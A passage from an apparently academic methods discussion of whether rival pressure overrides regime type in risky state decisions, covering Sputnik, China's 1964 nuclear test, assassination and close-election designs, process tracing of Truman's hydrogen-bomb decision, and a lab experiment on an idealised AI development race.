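The years of warning are themselves evidence, because American leaders knew that a rival might well launch the first satellite but moved faster only once the public knew too. In May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to Eisenhower, described the first satellite as "a race that we cannot afford to lose", and CIA officials repeatedly urged haste. The administration nevertheless chose the navy's Vanguard project, which would not be ready until 1958, over an army proposal to launch one a year earlier. Vanguard carried better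 instruments and kept military rockets out of view.

### What part of the response was pressure

At a press conference five days after the launch, Eisenhower said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Democrats attacked him at once. Senator Stuart Symington called for a special session of Congress and an end to the ceiling on defence spending. Eisenhower had photographs suggesting that the Soviet Union was not far ahead in missiles. In November, Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph the launch sites, but he kept the photographs secret. As a result, the voters he was accountable to saw a larger threat than he did.

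This chain of events began with a rival's action and continued through democratic institutions. A study of one state cannot show how much each contributed to the result. A researcher would need a second state that was equally exposed to Soviet missiles but whose leader could ignore public alarm. No such state existed in 1957, because the countries with the most to fear from those missiles were mainly American allies, and most of those allies were democracies.

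Other things were happening in the United States. Douglass notes that a recession and the court-ordered desegregation of schools in Little Rock, Arkansas, had dominated the news in September. On 6 December the first attempt to launch an American Vanguard satellite failed on live television, which frightened the public again, though no Soviet action caused the failure. Domestic groups also had plans waiting, so Sputnik explains the timing of the 1958 education act better than its contents. Congress had rejected some 50 bills for student loans and scholarships in 1956, and in September 1958, with Sputnik as the argument, it passed a large act that included student loans.

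The space budget is the usual measure of the American reaction. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) began work on 1 October 1958. It combined several existing programmes (Distillations, *Sputnik Fever*, 2014), so even its early budgets were not all new money. Its budget rose from $744 million in 1961, or about 0.9% of federal spending, to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4% (Kantor and Whalley, *Moonshot*, 2023).

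Most of that growth came too late to be a simple response to Sputnik. The 1961 budget was an eighth of the 1966 budget. Between those budgets, John F. Kennedy had become president, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had orbited the earth, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed. Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, about five weeks after Gagarin's flight and the failed invasion. Eisenhower and Kennedy governed under the same constitution and faced the same rival, so regime type cannot explain why Eisenhower resisted a space race and Kennedy declared one. The difference may come from the two men, but Gagarin's flight had also raised the pressure.

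A large budget is not in itself risk-taking. Choosing a crewed landing with a deadline over robotic probes did endanger astronauts, three of whom died in a fire in 1967, but decisions about nuclear forces are closer to the kind of risk at issue here. In December 1957 the NATO allies agreed in principle to accept American medium-range missiles. The United States later placed some in Italy and Turkey, where they were vulnerable to a surprise attack and so gave each side a reason to fire first in a crisis. In 1958 the air force also began trials of keeping armed bombers in the air, a practice that later led to crashes that scattered radioactive material in Spain and Greenland. A safer option existed in both cases. But Eisenhower had agreed in March 1957, half a year before Sputnik, to station similar missiles in Britain, so the missile policy predated the shock.

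### Space contracts and the limits of a clever design

Kantor and Whalley found a way to isolate the effects of NASA's spending on the American economy. Comparing counties with and without space contracts would have been misleading, because NASA was in a hurry and bought from firms that were already good at the work and might have grown anyway.

They used the CIA's declassified estimates of Soviet space technology from the years after Sputnik to list the technologies a space programme needs. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies, and classed an industry in a county as having high space capability if its patents matched the list. Using manufacturing data from 1947 to 1992, they compared how those industries and others changed from before the space race to after it. They used a Soviet list because NASA's own purchases would have reflected where promising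 American firms already were, while Soviet technology choices had no reason to depend on which American counties were about to prosper.

The two groups of industries followed nearly the same trends before the space race, which supports the comparison. Afterwards the capable industries received more NASA money and grew faster. The estimated benefit fell between versions of the study. In 2023 Kantor and Whalley estimated that each dollar spent on contractors added about $1.60 to local manufacturing output. Whalley put the figure at about $0.30 in an interview about the published version (reposted in a Shanghai university's newsletter, SUFE 2025). The capable industries still grew by 35 to 50% relative to others, but the gains did not spread to their neighbours.

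Kantor and Whalley's study does not identify why the United States reacted as it did, even though it uses intelligence about a rival and begins with Sputnik. Every American county experienced Sputnik, the recession and Kennedy's election at the same time, so comparing counties cancels out all three. If capable industries grew by 60% and others by 20%, the estimated effect of the programme would be 40 percentage points whether Congress had funded it out of fear of the Soviet Union or to create jobs. Kantor and Whalley describe Sputnik as the cause of the space race, but only as historical background, and they do not test the claim. Explaining the reaction would require comparing governments that the satellite affected to different degrees.

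### China's nuclear test as a common shock

China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, comes closer to that design because several governments in Asia and the Pacific had reason to fear it.

| | Regime | American alliance | Later nuclear policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Democracy | No | Approved early work on a nuclear explosive and tested one in 1974 |
| Japan | Democracy | Yes | Studied the option in secret but renounced nuclear weapons in 1967 |
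| Australia | Democracy | Yes | Planned a reactor that could have supplied a weapons programme, then shelved it in 1971 |
| Taiwan | Autocracy | Yes | Began a secret weapons programme in the late 1960s, which American pressure later stopped |

Taiwan, the only autocracy among the four states, and one of the three democracies went furthest towards a weapon. This is hardly evidence of a regime effect, because two states picked at random would include Taiwan half the time.

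Alliances fit the pattern about as well as regimes do. India was the only one of the four states without an American guarantee and the only one that tested a device. A comparison restricted to American allies seems to support the regime explanation more, because Taiwan, the autocracy, sought a bomb and the two democracies did not. But the same event threatened the four states to very different degrees, and it threatened Taiwan most. China claimed Taiwan as its own territory and had shelled islands under Taiwanese control in 1958, while Australia was thousands of kilometres away.

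Adding a control for alliances would not solve the problem, because China's 1964 nuclear test changed the alliances. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told American officials privately that Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did. In January 1965 President Lyndon Johnson assured him that the United States would defend Japan. The strength of the guarantee after 1964 is therefore a post-treatment variable. Protection also gave the United States leverage over its allies. Taiwan's government wanted to continue its nuclear weapons programme but could not, so its record understates how much risk it was willing to take.

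Comparing India with a personalist regime that feared China and had no protector would help separate the effects of regime and alliance, but there is no such case. Sukarno's Indonesia comes closest. Its officials talked about building a bomb, but Sukarno was on friendly terms with China at the time.

The test was not a complete surprise either, because the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had announced in late September that China might soon explode a device. It also came two days after Nikita Khrushchev lost power in Moscow and one day after Britain voted in a new government. India had lost a border war to China in 1962 and fought Pakistan in 1965, so a researcher who dates India's change of policy to 1965 or later has at least two wars to consider alongside the bomb.

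### Assassins who missed

Accidents can also change who governs a country while its rivals stay the same. The resulting change in the country's risk-taking measures the regime effect, provided that the accident changed the regime and not only the leader. Joseph Stalin died suddenly in March 1953, and the Korean War, which he had helped to prolong, ended in July. But Eisenhower had taken office in January with a promise to end the war, so either change of leader could explain why it ended. Because one case can't separate these explanations, researchers collect many such events.

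*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) compares what happened after assassination attempts that killed a national leader with what happened after attempts that failed. It covers 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 were fatal. Comparing countries with and without attempts would be misleading because attempts are more common in troubled countries, but whether an attempt succeeds depends much more on luck. In November 1939, for example, a bomb in a Munich beer hall exploded 13 minutes after Adolf Hitler had left.

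A transition to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after a successful assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt. This is a large effect, but it rests on few events. Even if all 59 leaders killed had been autocrats, the effect would amount to fewer than eight additional transitions.

This finding suggests a way to estimate how regimes affect risk. Suppose that states started disputes 3 percentage points less often after successful assassinations than after failed ones, and that the whole difference came from the additional democracies. Dividing the change in disputes by the change in the probability of democracy would give the effect of a transition:

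3 / 0.13 ≈ 23 percentage points

The division also turns an error of one point in the dispute rate into an error of almost eight points in the estimated effect. The assumption behind the division is a bigger problem, because a killing removes a particular person as well as, sometimes, a regime, and it can set off a succession struggle or a campaign of revenge. Jones and Olken found that successful assassinations tended to intensify small conflicts already in progress, which is hard to attribute to democracy.

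A failed assassination attempt has consequences too, because a leader who survives may use it to justify purging his colleagues and tightening control. The comparison therefore measures how a leader's death differs from a narrow escape, not from an ordinary year.

### Close elections

Elections replace leaders more often than assassinations do, but their results are not random. *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager 2024) gives the example of voters who choose an older, experienced leader because they expect a war. Older leaders would then appear to cause conflicts that voters had already expected.

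The study avoids this problem with a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold. Here the threshold is a tied vote between an older and a younger candidate. The estimated effect is the rate of conflict when the older candidate wins minus the rate when the older candidate loses, as the margin approaches zero in both cases. Countries where the older candidate narrowly won should resemble those where the older candidate narrowly lost, including in the threats they face.

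Bertoli and colleagues studied close elections between candidates of very different ages and found that countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict when the older candidate won. In presidential democracies, the effect was much larger when the president's party also controlled the legislature, which fits the idea that institutional checks limit the influence of a leader's character. But the effect was also larger in well-established democracies, where checks are usually strong, and neither legislative control nor how established a democracy was varied by chance. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence that character matters even more in personalist regimes, where nobody can check the leader.

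The candidates in a close election may differ in more than age. The older one may also have more experience or more years in government, and any of these could explain caution in office. The institutions stay the same whoever wins, so the result is good evidence about individual leaders, Waltz's first image, but only indirect evidence about the internal structure of states, his second. It bears on the regime effect to the extent that regimes select different kinds of leaders, as Weeks argues they do.

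*Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2022) used the same design to study what happens when a challenger defeats an incumbent. Its main sample has 2,493 national elections since 1945. Its measure of peace rose by 0.10 standard deviations after an incumbent's defeat, a change that chance could easily explain. Electing a younger candidate made little difference to the paper's overall index of a country's performance. This does not directly contradict Bertoli and colleagues, because the index combines peace with the economy, trade, human development and democracy, and only one of the two studies concentrates on large differences in age. Still, it is a reason not to expect a change of leader to transform a country's behaviour.

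To distinguish a 20% rate of conflict from a 10% rate by the usual statistical standards, this design needs about 200 narrow wins and 200 narrow losses. Marx and colleagues' main estimate for their overall index used 898 elections, but to reach that number they had to include margins of up to 15.3 percentage points, which most people would not call close. To compensate, they fitted a line to the results on each side of a zero margin and measured the gap between the lines at that point. They obtained nearly the same estimate when they kept only margins below 2.4 points and treated the winner as random.

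The close-election method also requires that nobody can fix the result. If incumbents can add a few votes whenever they are about to lose, narrow incumbent victories will be unusually common. Marx and colleagues found no such pattern in the full sample, but they did find one among elections that experts rated as not free and fair. They suggest that the ratings could have created this pattern, since experts may be more likely to call an election unfair when the incumbent wins. Manipulation remains a serious concern for comparisons between regimes, because the method is least reliable in countries where leaders face the weakest checks.

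Andrew Bertoli compared countries that barely qualified for the football World Cup with countries that barely missed it, on the theory that taking part produces a surge of nationalism. The study covers qualification from 1958 to 2010, according to Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017). In an early version, excerpted by Washington Monthly, the qualifiers became significantly more aggressive in the World Cup year, and the increase was larger in authoritarian states than in democracies. A shock that affects several regimes can reveal this kind of interaction, although here the pressure came from a country's own supporters rather than from a rival. Close qualifying results determined which countries took part but not which were authoritarian, so other differences between authoritarian states and democracies could explain the larger increase.

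Few of these domestic accidents are relevant to the override claim, which concerns only states under high pressure. If a fifth of the 59 assassinations took place during intense rivalries, only about 12 would be relevant.

### A checklist of failures

- Anticipation: the researcher should record when each group of decision-makers learned of the event, and check whether the outcome had begun to move before then.
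- Simultaneous events: a useful test is to repeat the analysis with false dates. If an imaginary shock in October 1956 produces as large a change as the real one in October 1957, the method is picking up something else.
- A long delay: the researcher should decide how long after the shock to measure the outcome before looking at the results.
- Unequal exposure: if the states with one type of regime are also nearest to the rival, a larger response may only reflect a larger threat.
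- Contaminated comparisons: states that count as unexposed may react as well. If exposed states raise their risk by 30 points and supposedly unexposed ones by 10, the design reports an effect of 20.
- Rigged chance: narrow wins and near misses should look alike in everything that happened before them.
- The wrong outcome: budgets, speeches and new agencies are easy to count but may involve no risk-taking.
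- Choosing only shocks that drew a response: Sputnik is famous largely because Americans reacted to it. Suppose personalist regimes respond to 40 of 100 rival breakthroughs and democracies to 20 of 100. A researcher who collects only the memorable cases will find that both regimes responded every time, and the gap of 20 points will vanish, exactly as the override claim predicts. The remedy is to choose the events by a rule that ignores what followed, such as the first nuclear test by every state that has openly carried one out. North Korea's test in 2006 then belongs on the list, although neither South Korea nor Japan built a bomb in reply.

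## Tracing single decisions through the documents

Studying a sudden shock can show that a government changed course, but not why. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb five months after the Soviet atomic test. During those months communists took power in China and members of Congress campaigned for the weapon, so researchers cannot tell from the timing alone whether the Soviet threat or American politics led to his decision. *Process tracing* means testing rival explanations of one case against evidence of how leaders reached the decision, mostly letters, minutes, memoranda and diaries, and the dates on them.

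### From explanations to predictions

The researcher first states the explanations so that evidence can distinguish them. "The Soviet threat mattered" and "domestic politics mattered" can both be true, so a document that supports one need not count against the other. It would be better to compare the claim that only the Soviet threat influenced Truman with the claim that only Congress and the voters did. The second claim is a regime explanation, although in this case accountability pushes a leader toward risk.

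Before reading the files, researchers should next work out what each explanation implies about the timing of the decision, the arguments officials used in private, the people who took part and the options they rejected. If the threat alone moved Truman, the files should show work on the bomb speeding up after news of Soviet progress, and officials rejecting restraint because it would leave the country exposed. If politics alone moved him, the files should show the decision following moves in Congress, and officials rejecting restraint because it would look weak. Researchers who read the files first can find that almost any record seems to fit the explanation they favour.

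Researchers then look for evidence that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other. Truman's public warnings about possible aggressors are of little use, because he would have given them under either explanation. A private count of the senators who would punish him for refusing the bomb would be far more useful.

Even two clearly defined rival explanations may leave out the true one. The *2019 Addendum* to a standard article on process tracing describes work by Zaks (2017), who pointed out that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. Truman may have needed both reasons, or either might have been enough. A careful researcher lists each of these possibilities as a separate explanation.

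### Four tests

Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), the standard article, sorts evidence into four tests by what researchers can infer from finding it or failing to find it.

A *straw-in-the-wind* test uses evidence that is only slightly more likely under one explanation than under another. If Truman's aides kept a folder of newspaper cuttings about Soviet science, that would slightly favour the pressure explanation, but the aides of a president worried about voters might keep the same folder.

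An explanation must pass a *hoop* test to stay in contention. If the Soviet atomic test influenced Truman's decision, he must have known of it before he decided. He did, since he announced it on 23 September 1949. Passing the hoop test proves little, however, because everybody in Congress knew too.

BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, compares a *smoking-gun* test to finding a murder suspect with a recently fired gun. A diary entry by Truman saying that he agreed with the scientists but could not survive the reaction in Congress would strongly support the political explanation. The absence of such an entry would weaken it only a little, because presidents seldom write such things down.

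A *doubly decisive* test, which historical evidence rarely allows, confirms one explanation and eliminates the other. Suppose reliable intelligence had shown in December 1949 that the Soviet Union could not build a hydrogen bomb, while Congress went on demanding an American one. Truman would have dropped the project if he was responding only to the Soviet threat, and continued it if he was responding only to domestic politics.

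A hoop test eliminates an explanation only if the researcher is sure that the evidence would exist and survive if the explanation were true. The political scientist James Mahoney points out that when there is serious doubt, hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests.

### Putting numbers on a document

Researchers can use Bayes' rule to express these judgements as probabilities. They give each explanation a probability before seeing a document, then estimate how likely the document would be if that explanation were true. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, offer guidelines for doing this openly.

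Take the story that Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon and then said he had no choice. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds, and judges that such a record is 60% likely to exist if Soviet pressure explains the decision and 20% likely if domestic politics does. The probability of the pressure explanation becomes:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%

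Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. Here it is three to one, so even odds become three to one. The same calculation gives the four tests, with invented likelihoods and even odds at the start:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if the rival is true | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
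| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking-gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

The weakness of this method is that the likelihoods have to be guessed. If both guesses about Truman's question are off by 10 percentage points, the result could be as low as 62.5% (from likelihoods of 50% and 30%) or as high as 87.5% (from 70% and 10%). If both are off by 20 points, it could be anywhere from 50%, which would make the document worthless as evidence, to 100%.

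The 20% estimate is especially doubtful. A president who wanted the bomb for political reasons had a motive to ask about the Russians in front of his advisers, because the answer would give him a respectable justification. If the record is 50% likely under the political explanation, finding it raises the probability of the pressure explanation only to 55%. The likelihoods should also allow for the story probably having reached us second-hand.

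Readers who apply the rule correctly can also disagree because they started from different probabilities. With the original three-to-one ratio, a reader who began by giving the pressure explanation a 20% chance would move to 43%, and one who began at 80% would move to 92%.

Adding a third explanation can change the result more than either of these corrections. Suppose the researcher gives equal chances to pressure alone, politics alone, and a combination in which Truman needed both. If the record is 60% likely under the combination, as it is under pressure alone, those two explanations each end at 43% and politics alone falls to 14%. Without the combination, the same record put pressure alone at 75%.

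More documents help if they are independent. Three independent documents, each with a likelihood ratio of three to one, would raise even odds to 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. But if two of them repeat what their writers had read in the first, the probability is 75%, the same as with the first document alone.

### Four near-wars between democracies

The best-known use of process tracing in the debate about regimes is Christopher Layne's *Kant or Cant* (1994). Layne examined four crises in which democracies came close to fighting each other. He reasoned that if shared democracy kept the peace, the public should have opposed war and leaders should have avoided threats. If power and interest kept the peace instead, leaders should have threatened force when the stakes were high, and the weaker side should have given way.

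He concluded that power and interest explained all four outcomes. Owen's *How Liberalism Produces Democratic Peace* (1994), published in the same issue of *International Security*, defended the opposite view and discussed two of the crises.

| Crisis | Outcome | Layne's explanation | Owen's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trent*, 1861 | The United States released two Confederate envoys whom its navy had seized from a British ship | It could not fight Britain and the Confederacy at once | The same |
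| Venezuela, 1895–96 | Britain accepted an American commission on the border of British Guiana | Britain was overstretched and faced other rivals, including Germany | Liberals in the cabinet outvoted the prime minister |
| Fashoda, 1898 | France withdrew its expedition from the upper Nile | Britain was much stronger at sea and on the spot | Not discussed |
| Ruhr, 1923 | French and Belgian troops occupied a German industrial region, and Germany did not fight back | Germany had been disarmed | Not discussed |

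Owen argues that liberals trust states they regard as liberal, and that free speech and elections let them restrain leaders who do not share their views. In his theory, a democracy can therefore threaten another if its leader is illiberal or if its liberals do not regard the other state as liberal. Owen thinks this explains the *Trent* affair, because most Americans still saw Britain as a monarchy and most British liberals did not yet see the Union as fighting slavery.

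Owen and Layne disagree most directly about the British cabinet's vote of 11 January 1896. Eight days earlier, the German emperor had sent a telegram congratulating the Boers of southern Africa on defeating a British raid. Layne attributes the vote to the government's need to avoid making an enemy of the United States as well as Germany. Owen stresses how individual ministers voted. The colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, who admired the United States, led the ministers who wanted a settlement. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, would have accepted war and nearly resigned.

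The dates partly support Owen. In December, British newspapers were already expressing horror at the idea of war with the United States, so the German telegram cannot have created that feeling. But Britain was also short of allies before the telegram, and Chamberlain had a strategic motive because he was responsible for southern Africa.

The split in the cabinet is better evidence. All the ministers faced the same Germany and the same United States, so outside pressure alone cannot explain why they disagreed. A majority could also overrule the prime minister, so if Owen is right that Salisbury was willing to fight, a leader with the same views but no colleagues able to stop him might have gone to war. That would be a regime effect under pressure, though the inference depends on a judgement about what Salisbury would have done. Owen admits that nobody can prove what led officials on either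 side to defuse the crisis.

A second disagreement is about what leaders say in public. Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by power, suspect that governments call a state "liberal" when they need its friendship and "despotic" when they want to fight it. Owen checked whether liberals changed these labels during crises. He found one change, when British opinion moved towards the Union in late 1862, and attributed it to Abraham Lincoln's proclamation freeing the slaves in the rebel states.

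Britain was considering a French plan to mediate in the American Civil War, which would probably have required armed intervention. In October 1862 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, wrote to his foreign secretary that slavery was now a "great difficulty", and that the French were freer from the "Shackles of Principle". The letter is Owen's strongest evidence from a private source, and it is better evidence than a speech because Palmerston had no audience to impress. Layne's study of the *Trent* affair stops before this episode.

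The evidence still does not isolate the effect of liberal opinion. Lincoln issued the proclamation five days after the battle of Antietam, where his army had stopped a Confederate invasion, and Palmerston was also watching the war. Palmerston's secretary for war warned him that the European powers would have difficulty forcing terms on the Union.

The power explanation fits the *Trent* affair, Fashoda and the Ruhr well. In the Ruhr, France sent troops into Germany, a fellow democracy, and German weakness prevented a war. This counts against Owen's theory unless French liberals did not regard Germany as liberal. Owen's own cases support the theory less than their number suggests, because he used them to build it, and a theory designed to fit a set of crises will fit them whether or not it is true. Owen says that the cases illustrate his argument and do not test it.

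In most of Layne's cases, a rival's strength made a government more cautious. Systemic pressure makes governments less cautious, so his study does not test the override claim. Owen's wider study of a dozen American crises found that cabinets, legislatures and the public were often more belligerent than the head of government, which is a problem for the view that democracy restrains leaders. Records on the hydrogen bomb show the same pattern.

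### From advice against the bomb to an all-out effort

American scientists had worked slowly on a hydrogen bomb, the "Super", since the war. After the Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to start an all-out effort. The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949 and heard from intelligence officials and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. No member endorsed the effort, although the committee thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

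The advisers took the Soviet Union into account. They recommended studies of how to produce more fissile material, and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. Six of them wrote that an American hydrogen bomb programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb of its own. People who knew of the Soviet danger could therefore conclude that it did not require building a hydrogen bomb.

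In November the commissioners sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), with a covering letter from their chairman, David Lilienthal. Strauss and Gordon Dean, the two commissioners who did not side with the advisers, wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about arms control, and to build the weapon if that failed and the military agreed. Dean feared that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He also expected renunciation to have a bad effect on the American public and to make Western Europeans lose confidence.

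The memorandum is useful because it explains why Truman had to decide soon. It says that a congressional committee was preparing to act, that some of its members had returned from the weapons laboratories enthusiastic for an immediate programme, and that a public debate was probably near. It gives no date by which the Soviet Union might succeed. It says that the Soviet Union could probably develop the bomb about as fast as the United States, but that by 1956 the bomb might add little to the area American weapons could destroy.

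Nobody proposed to Truman that the United States wait for a Soviet test and then catch up, but the memorandum contained most of the elements of that plan. According to the memorandum, the United States would probably detect the first Soviet test. One commissioner, Henry Smyth, proposed an early review if new arms control talks failed, and observed that a decision against the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision for it.

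According to York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the advisers met again in early December, and none wanted to change his opinion. In January the Joint Chiefs urged Truman to find out whether a hydrogen bomb would work. On 31 January he announced that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In his letter to Lilienthal (1950), in the *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, he ordered the commission to determine whether such a weapon was technically feasible and to settle the scale and pace of the work with the Department of Defense.

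This sounds more cautious than it was, because the same letter required work on the bomb's casing and its means of delivery to proceed at the same time, as the acting defence secretary, William Foster, later reminded his colleagues in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March, according to The New York Review of Books. In August, scientists still could not say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible, according to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950).

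A researcher therefore has to explain two decisions. On 2 February, between the two, British police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The Nuclear Museum notes that Fuchs had attended the early American conference on the Super. His arrest could help explain the March order, but it came too late to explain the January one, unless news of his confession had reached Truman a few days earlier.

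### Which predictions hold

| | If only Soviet pressure moved Truman | If only domestic politics moved him | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Slow work speeds up after the Soviet test | The decision comes when Congress is about to act | Both |
| Private arguments | Officials discuss what the Soviet Union can do | Officials discuss Congress and public opinion | Both |
| Participants | Soldiers and intelligence officials shape the advice | Members of Congress press for the bomb | Both |
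| Rejected options | Restraint would leave the country exposed | Restraint would look weak | Dean gave both reasons |

Each explanation passes its own tests, and no test eliminates either. Comparing groups of advisers helps a little. The scientific advisers faced no voters and opposed the bomb, which suggests that the Soviet threat was not enough to persuade everyone who was free of electoral pressure. But the Joint Chiefs faced no voters either, and they favoured it. The two groups may have disagreed because of their professions rather than their distance from elections.

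On the day Truman approved the work, he also ordered a review of American objectives and military plans in light of Soviet nuclear capabilities, according to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. A purely strategic decision would more naturally have followed such a review. But an urgent threat might justify starting both at once, so the timing is only straw-in-the-wind evidence against a purely strategic motive.

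The evidence best supports a combination of systemic pressure and regime effects. The Soviet test put the hydrogen bomb on the agenda, and the commissioners' memorandum shows that Congress hastened the decision. These records don't show whether Truman would have refused if Congress had been indifferent. The systemic pressure also came from more than the atomic test, since York places the debate after a communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet blockade of Berlin and communist victories in China.

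The override claim depends on whether the Soviet threat alone was enough to make Truman order the bomb. If he also needed a push from Congress and the voters, a president free from them would have refused the bomb despite the threat, and no president would have ordered it without the threat. Institutions would then have made a difference only under high pressure, which is the opposite of what the override claim says.

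### Whether the Soviet programme depended on the American one

Records that became available after the Soviet collapse give two dates that Soviet accounts had left out. In June 1948, a few months after Fuchs had passed on new information about American research, the Soviet government ordered theoretical work on a hydrogen bomb. It ordered scientists to build one on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement.

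The first date rules out the claim that the Soviet programme began as a response to Truman's announcement, although American research and the American atomic monopoly were both reasons to begin it. The second date is consistent with the announcement having accelerated the work. But the successful atomic test of August 1949 had also freed Soviet scientists to work on the next weapon, so Stalin might have given the order in early 1950 anyway.

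Whether American restraint would have stopped Stalin is harder to establish. Andrei Sakharov, who joined the Soviet project in 1948, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin, who would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or a sign of weakness. The American advisers also thought their own programme would not affect the Soviet one. Sakharov knew the Soviet programme well, but he was a young physicist outside Stalin's circle and published his opinion some forty years later.

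Two very different regimes made the same choice, which is consistent with pressure overriding their institutions but also with a large regime effect. Suppose a democracy in Truman's position would have built the bomb 60% of the time and a regime like Stalin's 95% of the time. If the two decisions were independent, both states would have built it in 57% of such races, despite the 35-percentage-point gap between them.

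The documents show a clearer difference in how the two governments decided. American advisers signed written objections, and three of five commissioners agreed with them. Historians know of no comparable Soviet dissent. This may mean that Soviet officials had no doubts, or that they had doubts but thought it unwise to record them.

### Stated reasons and missing files

Leaders cite foreign threats to justify what they want for other reasons, so the likelihood ratio for a public statement like Truman's is close to one.

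Private records are usually better, especially if the writer made them before the decision and had no reason to invent their contents. But they are not neutral. The commissioners wrote to persuade a president. Lilienthal opposed the bomb, and the warning about Congress gave him a reason to press for an early announcement against it.

Later testimony is also subject to hindsight. At a security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer said that his committee's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces the exchange in which a lawyer asked whether the annex Oppenheimer signed had stated that a super bomb "should never be produced", and he agreed that it had. The annex also says that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of the weapon until the climate of world opinion changed, so his memory had some basis. But anyone who had only the testimony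 would have underestimated how firmly the majority opposed the bomb.

Archives also open unevenly. The American advisers' report stayed largely secret until 1974, and records of current decisions about AI may take as long to appear. Soviet files opened later and less completely, and a government that punishes dissent leaves less evidence of it. Suppose serious internal opposition would leave a readable record 90% of the time in the United States but only 5% of the time in Stalin's Soviet Union. A researcher who starts with a 50% probability of opposition should lower it to 9% after finding nothing in the American files, but only to 49% after finding nothing in the Soviet files.

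## Laboratory experiments on technology races

In a laboratory, an experimenter can create situations with high and low pressure and randomly assign participants to them. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody has measured, so high pressure is not tied to a particular history, neighbourhood or regime. Archives, by contrast, can't show what Truman would have done with an indifferent Congress, because he never faced one.

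These experiments are limited because the participants are not governments. They play for a few pounds, and nobody dies if they choose badly. An experiment can show that pressure or a decision rule can change how people take risks, but the effect may be much larger or smaller in a real state.

### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited paid volunteers online and matched them in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company racing to develop a technology. Each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival chose. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds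 on average. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The danger was a setback that cost the winner everything earned in the race. Its probability was:

risk of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

Only the winner risked losing everything, with a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%. When the maximum was 60%, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

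Under these rules, taking a small risk greatly raises a player's expected score. In a nine-round race with a maximum of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 99 points, allowing for a 10% chance of losing everything. Even a player who is neither fearful nor reckless therefore has reason to choose Unsafe at least once.

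Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at the 90% maximum and 55.8% at the 60% maximum. They also expected people with a taste for risk to choose Unsafe more often. They measured this taste by asking each participant to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but the choice of gamble did not predict behaviour in the race.

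The experimenters later added the 10% maximum, where the Unsafe rate was 64%. The difference from the other two groups is significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions, which adjust for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The groups also differed in more than the risk they faced. They played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the players at the 10% maximum and 23% at the 60% maximum.

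### Copying the rival

The findings about pressure come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after their predictions failed. The regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants. When the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, a player who had chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next (coefficient 0.607), enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%.

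A rival's conduct is part of systemic pressure, and these players had no legislatures, parties or generals. The result therefore suggests that a rival's risk-taking can lead people to take risks even without the influence of institutions, and even if they don't particularly like gambling. But players may also have matched their rivals' risks out of resentment or simple imitation.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). In the model that leaves out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.113). The full model also implies different effects after other kinds of round:

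| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
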